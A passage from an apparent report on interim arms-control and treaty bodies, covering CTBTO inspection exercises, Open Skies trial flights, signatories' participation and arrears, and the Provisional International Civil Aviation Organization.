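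The organisers had scattered a dozen suspicious features over the 1,000 square kilometres, including a patch of scraped ground, an orange trailer with no obvious purpose and a new-looking concrete platform over a borehole. The inspectors found several of them but could not tell whether they formed a pattern. After the first phase they refused to rule out some of the areas, which annoyed the Arcanians.

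The best argument was about managed access. Arcania declared a restricted site of 2 by 2 kilometres, as the treaty allows, but also limited movement up to 500 metres outside it. The team leader, Wang Jun of the CTBTO, considered the extra limit a breach of the treaty. John Walker, a British disarmament expert playing an Arcanian official, told him to take it or leave it. Wang announced that his team would pack up, but after a teleconference with a virtual director-general he proposed an extra flight over the site with radiation detectors, and Walker accepted.

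The real host imposed limits too. The Kazakh authorities, possibly with Russian backing, did not allow soil samples. Inspectors could collect air samples but not analyse them, so the controllers invented the laboratory results and then had trouble fitting them to the real readings. For safety reasons, inspectors could spend only six hours a day in the field.

The team found no evidence of a recent nuclear explosion. CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2008 (IFE08)* concludes that an earthquake most probably caused the suspicious data. Wang told Arms Control Today that if relevant radioactive substances had been present, "we would have found them". The exercise could not show that the team would have found them, because the organisers had made up the results of the sample analysis.

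The evidence for the other instruments is better. The geophysical instruments detected changes in the ground from Soviet tests more than twenty years earlier. The seismic sensors also located several small blasts, equivalent to kilograms of dynamite, that local people had apparently set off at the edge of the search area. Those blasts tested the sensors more convincingly than anything in the scenario because nobody had planned them as part of the exercise.

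Wind, rain and cold delayed the first overflight by days. Impurities in Kazakh diesel repeatedly stopped the camp's computer-controlled generators, while the simpler local ones kept running. The commission spent about $6 million on the exercise, not counting contributions from the European Union and equipment from eight states.

### Jordan, 2014

Over the next six years the commission worked on these weaknesses in smaller exercises and field tests. It improved its field communications and acquired containers that could be flown in and used as workspaces. It also added techniques it had not used in Kazakhstan, including xenon measurement and gravity mapping. American experts, who had been absent in 2008, now took part.

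Experts from China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the new scenario. A task force considered 150 locations before choosing the sites. To make the evidence realistic, the organisers set off three chemical explosions and injected radioactive gases into some of the samples before the field laboratory analysed them. Only the control team knew the answer in advance.

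This time the accused state was Maridia. Inspectors marked 29 areas of interest on their maps and within ten days were concentrating on two. In one they found a locked door in a hillside and drew air from behind it through a tube. On the hill above, an inspector was wiping a pipe for traces when its cap came off in his hand. The senior Maridian representative demanded an explanation and threatened to keep the team away from the site.

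The other area was an old quarry, where Maridia quickly declared a restricted site. From outside it, inspectors could see cracked buildings and a pipe with wires coming out of the ground. Maridia delayed the machines for sampling underground gas by a few days, but once they arrived, the team found argon-37, xenon-133 and another form of xenon. Maridia blamed the tremor on an earthquake, the xenon detected by monitoring stations on a medical isotope plant, and radioactive iodine at the quarry on a spill from a groundwater study. The limestone might account for the argon, according to Mackby, but the xenon in the ground was much harder to explain.

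The inspectors found the right place, even though the first phase lasted ten days instead of 25. Experts who spoke to Mackby were positive overall but said that some inspectors had missed obvious signs and that the team should have taken more samples. A camera and some radiation detectors also failed, perhaps because the commission had not tested them often enough in storage.

Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, went further, saying in CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014) that it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us". But the organisers had chosen a site that suited the techniques and had put the gas into the samples by hand. After a real test, the gas has to seep to the surface through cracks in the rock, and it may not if the rock fully contains the explosion. Walker, who had moved from playing an Arcanian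 official to leading the evaluation team, judged more cautiously that the exercise had succeeded "on its own terms".

Estimates of the cost differ. Mackby reports that the secretariat spent $10 million and that the European Union and ten countries contributed another $10 million in cash and in kind. Kimball, in *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*, gives an estimate of $10.3 million, including contributions in kind. Some of the difference may come from different ways of valuing borrowed instruments and experts.

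### Namibia, 2026

The commission planned to hold two workshops on the Jordan exercise in 2015 and to produce an action plan by the end of that year. The gap between the Jordan exercise and the next full one is more than a decade. The final build-up exercise took place in Hungary in 2024. New Era's *Floyd reappointed as CTBTO executive secretary* still named Sri Lanka as the next host, but in November 2025 the CTBTO announced that Namibia had confirmed it would host (CTBTO, 2025).

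In Jordan the commission had relied on signatories for several key instruments, but Summers and Bramnik list most of these techniques, including xenon measurement and infrared imaging, as "fully available" for Namibia. Argon-37 measurement is an exception. Inspectors in Jordan had the world's only portable laboratory for it, but for Namibia the commission could only analyse samples in a laboratory away from the site, and a field capability was still in development. The commission can evidently lose a capability between exercises when it depends on a borrowed instrument.

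Drilling would give the clearest proof of an underground test, but it was still only a concept. A hole costs several million dollars, and the commission did not drill in either of its first two exercises.

In Namibia the inspectors were based in the coastal town of Swakopmund. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, reported that they searched about 900 square kilometres of the Erongo Region for planted sites, at a cost of 150 million Namibian dollars. The area includes desert, dry riverbeds, mines and soil naturally rich in uranium, which makes it a useful place to test whether inspectors can tell natural radioactivity from traces of an explosion.

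In other respects the design may have been less demanding than Jordan's. According to Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026), the organisers planned to use artificial data, with no explosives or nuclear material. This is safer and easier for a host to accept, but artificial data cannot show whether a detector would pick up a real signal. Some of the equipment also went to Namibia by sea, which would be too slow for a real inspection with a six-day deadline.

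The exercise was due to end on 20 November, and no findings appear to be public yet. A full assessment will probably take much of 2027, if the evaluation goes at the pace planned after Jordan. The speed of the team's data processing will be worth checking, since one of the scenario's writers complained about it in Jordan. A recent review of the first two exercises, summarised in Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*, still recommended better data integration for Namibia.

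### The operational manual

The treaty leaves many practical questions to an operational manual, including how to train inspectors, conduct overflights and analyse samples. By 2005 the draft had grown to 766 pages, with many points in dispute. The commission's verification group, Working Group B, therefore agreed on a separate 174-page test manual for use in Kazakhstan. It gave inspectors rules to try out, and states could accept it without dropping their objections to the operational manual, as several made clear.

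Using the test manual exposed issues that the diplomats had not resolved. The two sides in Kazakhstan argued about whether Arcania could comment on the progress report before it went to Vienna. Nobody was sure what to do with information outside the inspectors' mandate that they had gathered by accident, or whether having to delete it would also mean deleting everything else from the same trip.

Practice in Kazakhstan also made an old dispute over satellite navigation look unnecessary. Some governments wanted to ban inspectors from using it, in case it revealed the exact location of sensitive sites. Inspectors used it throughout without a problem, and Arms Control Today pointed out that many mobile phones already had it.

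The manual is still a draft because only the first conference of the parties can approve it. The treaty allows the secretariat to change it later with the Executive Council's approval, without an amendment. The first version therefore doesn't have to be perfect, so there is less reason to argue over every page now.

### What an exercise cannot show

The exercises are good evidence that the commission can move 150 tonnes of equipment, house and protect a large team in rough country, and combine the results of many techniques. They also reveal problems, such as generator failures and missed clues, while these are still harmless. They provide much less evidence about the political side of an inspection.

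The first two exercises both assumed that the Executive Council had already approved the inspection. In a real case, governments would have four days to decide, perhaps on evidence as weak as the two tremors of June 2020 and under pressure from a powerful state on either side. The commission could rehearse the voting procedure, but delegates would risk nothing by voting yes in a rehearsal.

It is just as hard to simulate a host that wants to obstruct the inspectors. Walker made trouble in Kazakhstan to test the procedures, and he had no reason to let the exercise collapse. In Jordan the Maridians said permission for the sampling machines usually took three weeks, yet the machines arrived within days. A government hiding a nuclear test could drag out every such negotiation while the xenon decayed. The Kazakh ban on soil samples is probably a better guide to real behaviour than either piece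 of role-play, because it came from a friendly government protecting its actual interests.

An exercise is also easier because its organisers choose the site. For Namibia, they planned repeated visits, tests of communications and overflights, and training for local experts before the inspectors arrived. In a real inspection, the accuser would choose the site of a suspicious event, possibly a military area that no foreigner had visited, and the team would have to get there within six days in any season.

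The exercises also do not establish a success rate. The inspectors in Jordan found planted evidence that experts had designed for them to find, and that one success is little help in estimating their chance of catching a state that had prepared its own site in secret. To estimate that chance, the commission would need many blind trials, including some at sites with nothing to find. But a full exercise costs millions of dollars, and the commission has held only three in eighteen years.

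## What did the Open Skies states learn by flying before their treaty was in force?

The signatories of the Treaty on Open Skies rehearsed far more often than the test-ban commission. They flew about 350 trial missions over one another's territory between the treaty's signing on 24 March 1992 and its entry into force on 1 January 2002. This was possible partly because an observation flight needs far fewer people than an inspection camp, and many air forces already had a suitable aircraft.

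### What the treaty allows

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union allow each other's observation flights, but Moscow refused. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiating in February 1990. The treaty lets members photograph any part of one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. A host can restrict a flight for safety reasons but not for national security. Foreign aircraft may fly even over the White House, according to *The Treaty on Open Skies* (Clear and Block, 1999), a US Defense Department history.

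According to The Moscow Times (2020), the host learns of a flight three days ahead and of its route one day ahead, and may propose a different route. The host can also insist that the visitors use the host's aircraft.

The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) limits sensor resolution to 30 centimetres for cameras, 50 centimetres for heat sensors and 3 metres for radar. At 30 centimetres an analyst can recognise a military vehicle but not study it closely. The sensors must be commercially available to all members, and every member can buy copies of the images, which helps countries without spy satellites.

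Each member must accept a set number of flights a year and may not make more than it accepts. The United States has a quota of 42 but planned only nine flights for the treaty's first year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*.

### The part that applied early

Only a small part of the treaty applied provisionally, before entry into force. The Federation of American Scientists' article-by-article analysis, *Article XIII*, lists these provisions. They created the Open Skies Consultative Commission in Vienna, which decides by consensus, and required states to exchange practical information such as flight clearance numbers. The quotas and the right to fly did not apply provisionally, so every flight needed the host's consent until 2002. The commission was also not yet responsible for considering questions about compliance.

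The analysis dates provisional application from signature, but the Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*, a record kept by one of the treaty's two depositaries, gives 22 October 1993. The earlier date fits better with the commission's first session, which opened on 2 April 1992. The signatories had to extend the arrangement periodically and last did so in 2001.

*Open Skies*, a history of the treaty by Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004), lists 23 decisions that the commission had adopted by the end of 1997. On 29 June 1992 it agreed how to divide costs and how to calculate the lowest height at which a camera may operate. Later decisions dealt with radar, video, heat sensors and data formats. Unlike the drafts of the chemical weapons and test-ban commissions, these decisions were legally binding, because the negotiators had written the commission's power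 to decide into the treaty's clause on provisional application.

The commission's work slowed from 1995 because several ratifications were missing. After 1997 its working groups stopped meeting, with some questions still open.

### A flight in June 1991

Canada and Hungary carried out a demonstration flight over Hungary with a Canadian aircraft on 4–6 January 1990, a month before the treaty negotiations opened.

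Hungary and Romania then signed their own agreement on 11 May 1991, while the wider talks were stuck. Relations between them were tense, largely over the Hungarian minority in Romania, yet they negotiated the text and its annexes in less than six days. Each could fly over the other four times a year on 24 hours' notice. The agreement didn't limit how detailed the pictures could be, so the cameras didn't need complicated certification.

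They held a demonstration flight that June, before the agreement was in force. Dunay and colleagues describe it in detail:

1. On 28 June a Romanian An-30 landed at Tököl military airport outside Budapest. Hungarian officials split into three groups to check the fuselage, the electronics and the camera for anything hidden. They finished in under three hours because their own air force had flown the same type for decades.
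2. The aircraft made a short flight to calibrate the camera. The Romanian crew filed a flight plan, and the Hungarians approved it.
3. At 8 a.m. the next day, after a briefing on weather and safety, the An-30 took off. Observers from the other negotiating states followed in a second aircraft.
4. Over Hungary the crew photographed a civilian airport, a military college, an abandoned Soviet airfield and an exercise ground from 1,500 metres. The pictures showed details of 10 to 15 centimetres.
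5. Over Romania it was raining, and the crew went down to 200–250 metres to stay below the cloud. They photographed a military airfield, a training ground, an ammunition depot and a railway junction.
6. In Bucharest a joint team developed the film. The camera, a gift or loan from France, recorded each scene twice so that both countries could have an original.

This was more a demonstration than a test, because the college had put its heavy weapons on display for the occasion, but it still exposed problems. The crew had old navigation equipment and no detailed maps, so they had to fly over some sites three or four times, which the agreement would have forbidden on a real flight. The camera's focus was also slightly faulty, and some pictures came out badly.

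Later flights went better. By the end of 1998 the two countries had made more than 30, and 80 to 85 per cent of the pictures were good. A flight cost Hungary only about 5,000 euros, because the air force used its regular training hours and France supplied film that was about to expire.

### Who flew over whom

The larger programme started nine days after the treaty was signed, when Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg flew over Poland. Poland flew over them the following week. Of the 27 signatories, only Iceland and Kyrgyzstan never joined. Germany took part in 38 per cent of the flights. Another 42 flights included countries that had not signed, such as Finland and Bosnia and Herzegovina.

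A few examples from Dunay and colleagues and Clear and Block show the range:

| Date | Observer | Territory | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1992 | United Kingdom | Russia and Belarus | Used a British Andover |
| October 1995 | Germany | Russia | Crossed Siberia |
| April 1997 | Ukraine | United States | First military aircraft from the former Warsaw Pact to fly over the country |
| June 1999 | Russia | Germany | Covered US bases while the US was forming its Kosovo force |
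| July 2000 | Russia | United States | Flew from Washington to Alaska and the Aleutian Islands |

The states involved agreed on each flight separately and followed most of the treaty's rules, except that they shared the images only with each other and excluded some airspace "for various reasons". In 1999 they flew 64 missions, 39 per cent of the quotas the treaty would initially allow. Dunay and colleagues call this "some form of quasi-implementation", which fairly describes the flying but not the legal position, because any host could still refuse a flight.

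### How to measure 30 centimetres

Much of the technical work concerned the 30-centimetre limit on image resolution. A camera shows finer detail the lower it flies, so applying the limit requires working out the minimum height for each combination of camera, film and filter.

Under the method the commission adopted in June 1992, the aircraft photographs a target painted with pairs of black bars on a white background. The analysts find the narrowest bars they can still tell apart and scale the height accordingly:

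minimum height = height flown × (30 cm ÷ width of the narrowest visible bars)

In one German test from 900 metres, the narrowest visible bars were 17.7 centimetres wide. By this formula, the camera would reach the limit at about 1,525 metres. The full method also corrects for contrast and averages at least five pictures.

The treaty measures resolution by the width of a bar, but photographers usually count the bar together with the gap beside it. The treaty's 30 centimetres is therefore 60 by their standard, which disappointed many participants.

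People also differ in how much detail they can see, so during certification ten inspectors from different countries examine the negatives, and each names the narrowest pair they can separate. The organisers discard the highest and lowest answers and average the other eight.

Denmark, Russia and Canada flew three very different radar systems over targets in Hungary in the autumn of 1992. The commission adopted its method for measuring radar resolution that December.

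Germany held a full trial certification of its aircraft near Cologne in June 1997. Forty observers from 20 countries inspected the aircraft, the target and the film laboratory, and all 24 combinations of equipment and height passed. Three months later the aircraft, on a flight unrelated to Open Skies, collided with an American transport plane off Namibia, killing 33 people. Germany did not replace it and made its later trial flights in other countries' aircraft.

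At another trial in August 2001, five aircraft flew over two calibration targets, one German and one French. The targets gave minimum heights that differed by 20 per cent because their bars were spaced differently. It was useful to find this discrepancy before one government could accuse another of flying too low. In December the commission confirmed that a state could choose the target for its certification, but this did not by itself remove the difference.

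The practice paid off after entry into force. By July 2002 all the scheduled certifications had succeeded, and regular flights began on 1 August.

### What the flights did not settle

Weather was a persistent problem. Cameras could rarely operate below 800 to 1,000 metres without taking sharper pictures than the treaty allowed, so low cloud could ruin a mission. Safety concerns sometimes forced aircraft to fly too high. Over Bosnia in 1997, a Hungarian aircraft took poor pictures because NATO air traffic controllers kept it at 5,000 to 6,000 metres. They did so because an anti-aircraft battery had locked onto a NATO plane a few days earlier.

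Sharing equipment saved money but caused practical problems. Ten countries bought one container of cameras that any of them could hang under the wing of a transport plane. Mounting it took about six hours, and the crew could neither change the film nor repair a camera in flight. The commission agreed on general rules for costs in 1992, but its members were still discussing mission finances ten years later. Procedures for certifying heat sensors and radar were also unfinished in 2004, and trial flights suggested that radar images with a resolution of 3 metres might not be worth their cost.

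How much trust the flights created is harder to judge. Dunay and colleagues are enthusiastic, but some of them worked on Open Skies, and they don't measure trust before and after the flights. The access governments allowed is better evidence. Russia let foreign crews fly over intercontinental missile silos, which it would probably not have done if it had been convinced the flights were espionage.

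But the trials could not show how a government would react to a flight it did not want, because the two sides could leave out any part of a route that the host objected to.

### Why Russia and Belarus ratified late

To enter into force, the treaty needed 20 ratifications, including those of Canada and Hungary as depositaries and of every state or group that had to accept at least eight flights a year. By mid-1995, 22 states had ratified, and the only required ratifications still missing were those of Ukraine and the joint group of Russia and Belarus. The rule therefore let a few states delay the treaty, much as the list of 44 states does in the test-ban treaty.

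Ukraine's parliament failed to approve the treaty in 1996 and 1998, partly because of the cost of preparing airfields, and ratified it in March 2000. President Yeltsin submitted the treaty to Russia's parliament in September 1994. The Russian armed forces remembered American spy flights and feared more of them, but Dunay and colleagues consider the deadlock between Yeltsin and parliament a much more important cause of the delay. The United States also cared more about Russia ratifying START, a nuclear arms treaty, than about Open Skies. Russia's parliament approved the treaty in April 2001, more than a year after Yeltsin resigned. Belarus followed in May, and both countries deposited their ratifications on 2 November.

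Some evidence suggests that the trials helped. Russia flew more often from 1996 and became more cooperative in the commission, which allowed the members to agree on simpler certification rules. A note prepared for the Russian parliament in February 2001 argued that the treaty would increase Russia's information about the United States and NATO at little expense, and that Russia could earn money by leasing out its aircraft. Years of trial flights presumably made such estimates easier.

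But the reasons quoted from the note are intelligence and money, not trust in the other side. The change of president explains the timing better than the flights do, since Russia had been flying regularly for years without ratifying. The trials may even have made ratification less urgent, because Russia could already observe other countries while keeping the right to refuse their flights.

### The withdrawals of 2020 and 2021

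The United States left the treaty in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. Thirty-two members remain. A member can leave on six months' notice without giving a reason.

Besides the trials, members had made more than 1,000 flights under the treaty itself, so lack of practice was not the problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies Hits Milestone* reported that total while both countries still belonged. Members had also begun to certify digital cameras to replace film.

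The United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty by restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia denied this, and later left the treaty after it could not get assurances that the NATO members still in it would not pass their images to the United States. The two countries disagreed about where aircraft could fly and who could see the images. The trial flights had departed from the treaty's rules on the same two points.

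## How do states that have not ratified take part, and who pays?

A state joins the test-ban commission by signing the CTBT and does not have to ratify it. Russia and the United States are both members, although neither is currently a ratifying state. Members can largely choose how much to contribute, and some choose not to pay.

### The nine missing states

Nine of the 44 Annex 2 states have not ratified. Six of them have signed, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. The payment columns below come from two editions of CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026), which lists the signatories that have paid their yearly dues.

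| State | Signed | Dues for 2025, at year's end | Dues for 2026, by 23 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 24 September 1996 | Paid in full | Paid in part |
| Egypt | 14 October 1996 | Paid in full | Paid in full |
| Iran | 24 September 1996 | Nothing paid | Nothing paid |
| Israel | 25 September 1996 | Paid in full | Paid in full |
| Russia | 24 September 1996 | Paid in full | Paid in part |
| United States | 24 September 1996 | Paid in part | Nothing paid |
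| India | No | None owed | None owed |
| North Korea | No | None owed | None owed |
| Pakistan | No | None owed | None owed |

Of the 35 Annex 2 states that have ratified, 26 did so by the end of 1999 and three more in 2000. Only six have followed since, most recently Indonesia in February 2012. Tonga ratified in 2026 but is not an Annex 2 state, so its ratification brought the treaty no closer to entry into force. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said that September that progress with the remaining nine had "ground to a halt".

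### What a signature brings

A signatory has a seat in the plenary and receives the monitoring data and the data centre's analysis. Its nationals can work for the secretariat, which had 325 fixed-term staff at the end of 2025. Its institutes and companies can win contracts from the commission, which committed about $96 million to purchases and services in 2025, according to the CTBTO.

In return, the signatory owes its yearly contribution. It does not have to accept inspections, and if the treaty assigns it monitoring stations, it can put off building or connecting them for years.

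A state that has not signed gets much less. If it hosts or is due to host a station, it can attend technical meetings about the network as an observer, but it has no part in decisions, as NTI explains. Pakistan has this status.

### Selective participation

The United States has changed its approach several times. The Bush administration opposed the treaty and doubted that on-site inspections would work, so in 2002 it decided to withhold the roughly $800,000 of the US contribution meant for inspections, according to The Washington Times (2007).

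According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO)* (2018), American experts missed the exercise in Kazakhstan but joined the one in Jordan, and in May 2016 the United States hosted an inspection activity at its former test site in Nevada. The United States has also paid for projects it particularly wanted. CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States* records a pledge of up to $25.5 million to rebuild an underwater sound station in the French Southern Territories, weeks after another pledge of $8.9 million in kind.

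Congress restricted US funding for the commission in a section of the defense act for 2018. That section was still law in June 2026, when Foster (2026), a congressman from Illinois, proposed repealing it in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

China signed the treaty on the first day, but the CTBTO did not start receiving data from stations there until January 2014. The obstacle seems to have been largely political, since Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, won an arms control award partly for persuading China to let the data through. By December 2017, 21 years after signing, China had five certified stations, and the commission certified another, infrasound station IS16, in 2025.

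A host state can also stop sending data, as Russia appears to have done in 2019. On 19 August, CTBTO officials reported that four Russian sites had gone offline, days after a mysterious explosion. Equipment and communication links often fail, so a single outage would mean little, but four at such a moment look much more like a decision to withhold data. The outages alone cannot prove this, because staff in Vienna can see that data has stopped arriving but not whether a cable has broken or someone has switched the station off.

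On 2 November 2023 Russia revoked its ratification, which raised the number of missing Annex 2 ratifications from eight to nine. Russia kept its seat on the commission because the seat depends on its signature. It paid its 2025 dues in full, so it evidently still values membership.

Iran takes an active part in meetings but has paid nothing for 2025 or, by late August, for 2026. Sanctions may make payment difficult, and the commission could accept that as a reason to let Iran keep its vote. In March 2026 Iran (2026) told the commission's verification group that the secretariat should stop measuring background levels of radioactive noble gases until signatories agreed on rules for doing so. It also asked for more training and more posts for developing countries. The meeting opened nine days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the Iranian delegate condemned both countries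 at length.

American intelligence officials had their own interest in Iran's membership. In 2007 some told The Washington Times that the United States had no access to sensitive places in Iran and China, and that apart from seismic monitoring, CTBTO stations were the only way to watch for tests there. Iran's signature gave the commission access that the United States lacked, but the signature could not oblige Iran to keep a station running.

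Egypt and Israel pay reliably. Israel also hosted a workshop in April 2015 at which about 100 experts from 30 countries analysed the Jordan exercise. Egypt was the only Security Council member to abstain on Resolution 2310. In its March statement, Iran accused Israel of rejecting the CTBT, but both countries have signed the treaty and not ratified it.

India has been the firmest opponent. It blocked agreement on the treaty in Geneva in 1996, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026). India was one of three states to vote against it there. Pakistan has been more supportive, and affirmed its support for the treaty in 2018, when a CTBTO team held its first meeting with officials in the country. Also in 2018, after North Korea announced a halt to testing, Zerbo urged it to sign and offered the CTBTO's help in verifying any deal it made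 with the United States. North Korea still has not signed.

### The budget and the arrears

The commission's budget for 2025 was $81.5 million plus €57.8 million. The commission budgets in two currencies to reduce exchange-rate risk, and counts one euro as one dollar, which gives a total of $139.3 million. The total for 2026 is the same because signatories adopted "zero nominal growth" for 2026 and 2027, which means the budget does not rise with inflation and so buys a little less each year.

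The freeze is a problem for a network with many old stations. The CTBTO has put off replacing major equipment by extending its life, but warns that it cannot keep doing so. Signatories partly offset the freeze by giving up $12.4 million of a $26.1 million cash surplus from 2022 and 2023. Most of this, $9.9 million, went to maintaining and renewing the stations.

The freeze assumes that states pay what they owe, and in 2025 fewer of them did:

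| Share of the year's dues collected by 31 December | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar portion | 95.4% | 84.3% |
| Euro portion | 93.4% | 83.5% |

If the commission billed its members for the whole budget, it ended 2025 roughly $13 million and €9.5 million short. The United States probably accounts for most of this, because it is the largest contributor and few of the other members that had not paid in full owe large sums.

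The position in 2026 may be worse. By 23 August, 95 signatories had paid in full and 27 in part, according to the CTBTO, and the United States was not among them. The US share was nearly a quarter of the budget in 2007. If it is still close to that, a year without a US payment would cost the commission about $30 million.

European governments have become more worried over the year:

- In May, the EU noted a slight improvement in collection since December, but asked the secretariat for contingency plans in case dues stayed unpaid (European Union's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (2026)).
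- In June, it called the dues a legal obligation. Signatories had not yet agreed on the 2027 budget, and Working Group A, which handles money, had asked for a new version (European Union's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-sixth session* (2026)).
- In August, it told Working Group B, the verification group, that it was concerned about zero nominal growth. It urged "all States Signatories without exception" to pay their arrears, and supported the budget proposal that the secretariat had presented in July (European Union's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-seventh session* (2026)).

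The EU also said in August that data availability had stayed high in the first half of 2026, so the shortage of money had not yet visibly damaged the network. This is only mildly reassuring, because a station can run for years on equipment that is due for replacement.

### What a state loses by not paying

The United States lost its vote in May 2007 under the 365-day rule on unpaid dues. It owed $38 million, a CTBTO spokeswoman confirmed. Officials in Vienna feared that other countries would start withholding their dues too.

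Losing its vote was a mild penalty for the United States. It kept receiving the monitoring data, and most of the political appointees who dealt with the issue seemed untroubled. One American official said no Americans could work for the CTBTO until the government paid, but the founding resolution does not make jobs depend on payment. A vote also matters less in a body that tries to decide everything by consensus.

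The interim rule is nevertheless stricter than the permanent one. Once the treaty is in force, a member will lose its vote only when its arrears reach two full years' contributions, according to the treaty text published by Nuke Watch. Members will also be able to deduct what they paid to the commission from their later dues. This credit was presumably more attractive in 1996, when governments could expect to use it soon.

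The United States may have lost its vote again. Its 365 days to pay its 2025 bill run out during 2026, and it then loses its vote unless it has paid the rest or the commission has made an exception. The CTBTO's payment lists do not show which members can vote.

### Does easy membership discourage ratification?

The strongest objection to this arrangement is that it gives powerful states most of what they want from the treaty without its obligations, leaving them little reason to ratify. Iran (2026) made this argument to the commission in June, insisting that the secretariat remain provisional because "de facto implementation" of the treaty could reduce the incentive for certain nuclear-weapon states to ratify. Iran has not ratified either and is not paying, but that does not make the argument wrong. American officials who were unconcerned about losing their country's vote in 2007 pointed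 out that the United States would keep receiving the data.

The dates of ratification do not fit this argument well. By the end of 2000, 29 of the 35 Annex 2 states had ratified, but the commission had certified only 12 stations by mid-2001. Ratification therefore slowed before the network could provide much data. Colombia and Indonesia ratified in 2008 and 2012, after years in which they could get the same data without ratifying.

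Excluding non-signatories has not worked any better. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed in thirty years, even though this leaves them without a vote or a member's right to the data. Cuba was an observer in 2015 and signed and ratified in 2021, but it is not an Annex 2 state, and one case is little evidence of why governments join. The nine missing states seem to care more about their own weapons programmes and their rivals than about access to seismic data. Easy membership could still influence a government that is close to ratifying, but it is hard to see which of the nine is.

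Supporters of selective participation can point out that it has brought the commission data from China, regular payments from Egypt and Israel, and large American donations. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, argues that the United States benefits from an independent body even though it has its own sensors, because other countries can examine the evidence themselves without suspecting that Washington has shaped it. The 2026 dispute with China supports this argument, since outsiders could check the American claim against the network's data.

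Voluntary participation seems to work reasonably well for routine monitoring but much less well in a crisis. The Russian outages in 2019 suggest that it is least dependable when a state has something to hide. Membership also did not stop the United States and Russia from threatening in late 2025 to resume testing, as AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* describes.

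Ratification would not necessarily solve the money problem either. The United States has ratified the chemical weapons ban, yet the OPCW is missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of unpaid US dues (Deutsch 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The second Trump administration has also delayed or stopped payments to several UN bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform*. The arrears in Vienna therefore probably stem more from the US government's view of international organizations than from the test ban's legal status.

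The main benefit that signatories lack until the treaty is in force is the right to request an on-site inspection. The United States has shown no sign of ratifying, even though it suspects China of secret tests and so would seem to have good reason to want this right.

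## What becomes of an interim body when the treaty is late or never comes?

The test-ban commission has been an interim body for thirty years. The Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization lasted longer, from 1948 to 1995, and the organization it was preparing never came into being. The Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization lasted only 22 months before its permanent successor replaced it.

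### Civil aviation, 1945–1947

Delegates from 52 countries met in Chicago in late 1944 to agree on rules for civil flying after the war. They thought governments might take as long as three years to ratify a full convention, according to the permanent International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). So they also drew up a shorter Interim Agreement, which set up a provisional organization in Montreal.

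Each treaty needed 26 states to enter into force. The Interim Agreement did so in six months, on 6 June 1945, while the convention took almost 27 months. Joining the provisional organization was easier because a government only had to notify the United States that it accepted the agreement. It could also leave on six months' notice.

The *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation*, reproduced by Lawphil, describes the organization as "of a technical and advisory nature". Its council of up to 21 elected states could collect information, commission studies and make recommendations. It could arbitrate a dispute only if all the parties asked, and its decision bound them only if they had agreed to that beforehand. But members had to send in their aviation contracts, make their airlines report traffic and costs, and apply the council's technical recommendations "as rapidly as possible".

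They kept some of these promises better than others. The New Zealand Delegation's *Interim Assembly Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization* (1946), a report on the first assembly of members, found that governments had sent their contracts but that the response on statistics was "almost negligible", which it attributed to the disruption of the war. Governments were already applying many of the technical recommendations, which makes sense because a country gains from using the same signals and maps as its neighbours even if no treaty obliges it to. The assembly decided that it would be premature to make these recommendations legally binding.

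The organization had much less success with commercial rights, meaning which airlines could carry passengers on which routes. The Chicago conference had failed to agree on these rights, and a committee spent nine months drafting a treaty. Then Britain and the United States announced their own deal, and the United States refused to give any international body mandatory powers over commercial rights. Calling the draft "the basis" for an agreement was too strong for the council, which agreed only to circulate it as "a basis".

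### From recommendations to binding standards

The Chicago conference had drafted twelve technical annexes to the convention, on subjects such as air traffic control, pilots' licences, weather services, and search and rescue. According to ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*, the conference ran out of time to draft one on aircraft operations, so the provisional organization had to write it. Specialists from the member states revised the drafts. The council then approved them as recommendations and asked governments to adopt them in their national regulations.

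Some of this work involved comparing equipment. In October 1946, representatives of 60 countries watched demonstrations of American navigation equipment in Indianapolis. A month later, the organization's radio experts recommended the American system for guiding aircraft down to a runway, according to the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

The legal status of the standards changed once the convention was in force. The permanent council could now adopt a standard, which took effect unless a majority of states disapproved. Each state then had to follow it or tell ICAO how its own practice differed.

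The old recommendations took time to become binding. The permanent council approved its first standards only at its third session, according to a summary titled *International Civil Aviation Organization*. A 1948 New Zealand report, held by Papers Past, gives 1 January 1949 as the date for the annex on units of measurement and lists other annexes as still in draft. Governments therefore had several years to try the rules before they had to follow them.

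### A date for ratification

The Interim Agreement limited the provisional organization to three years, so it would have expired in June 1948. The members finished 14 months before then, but a different date probably influenced their timing more than the three-year limit did.

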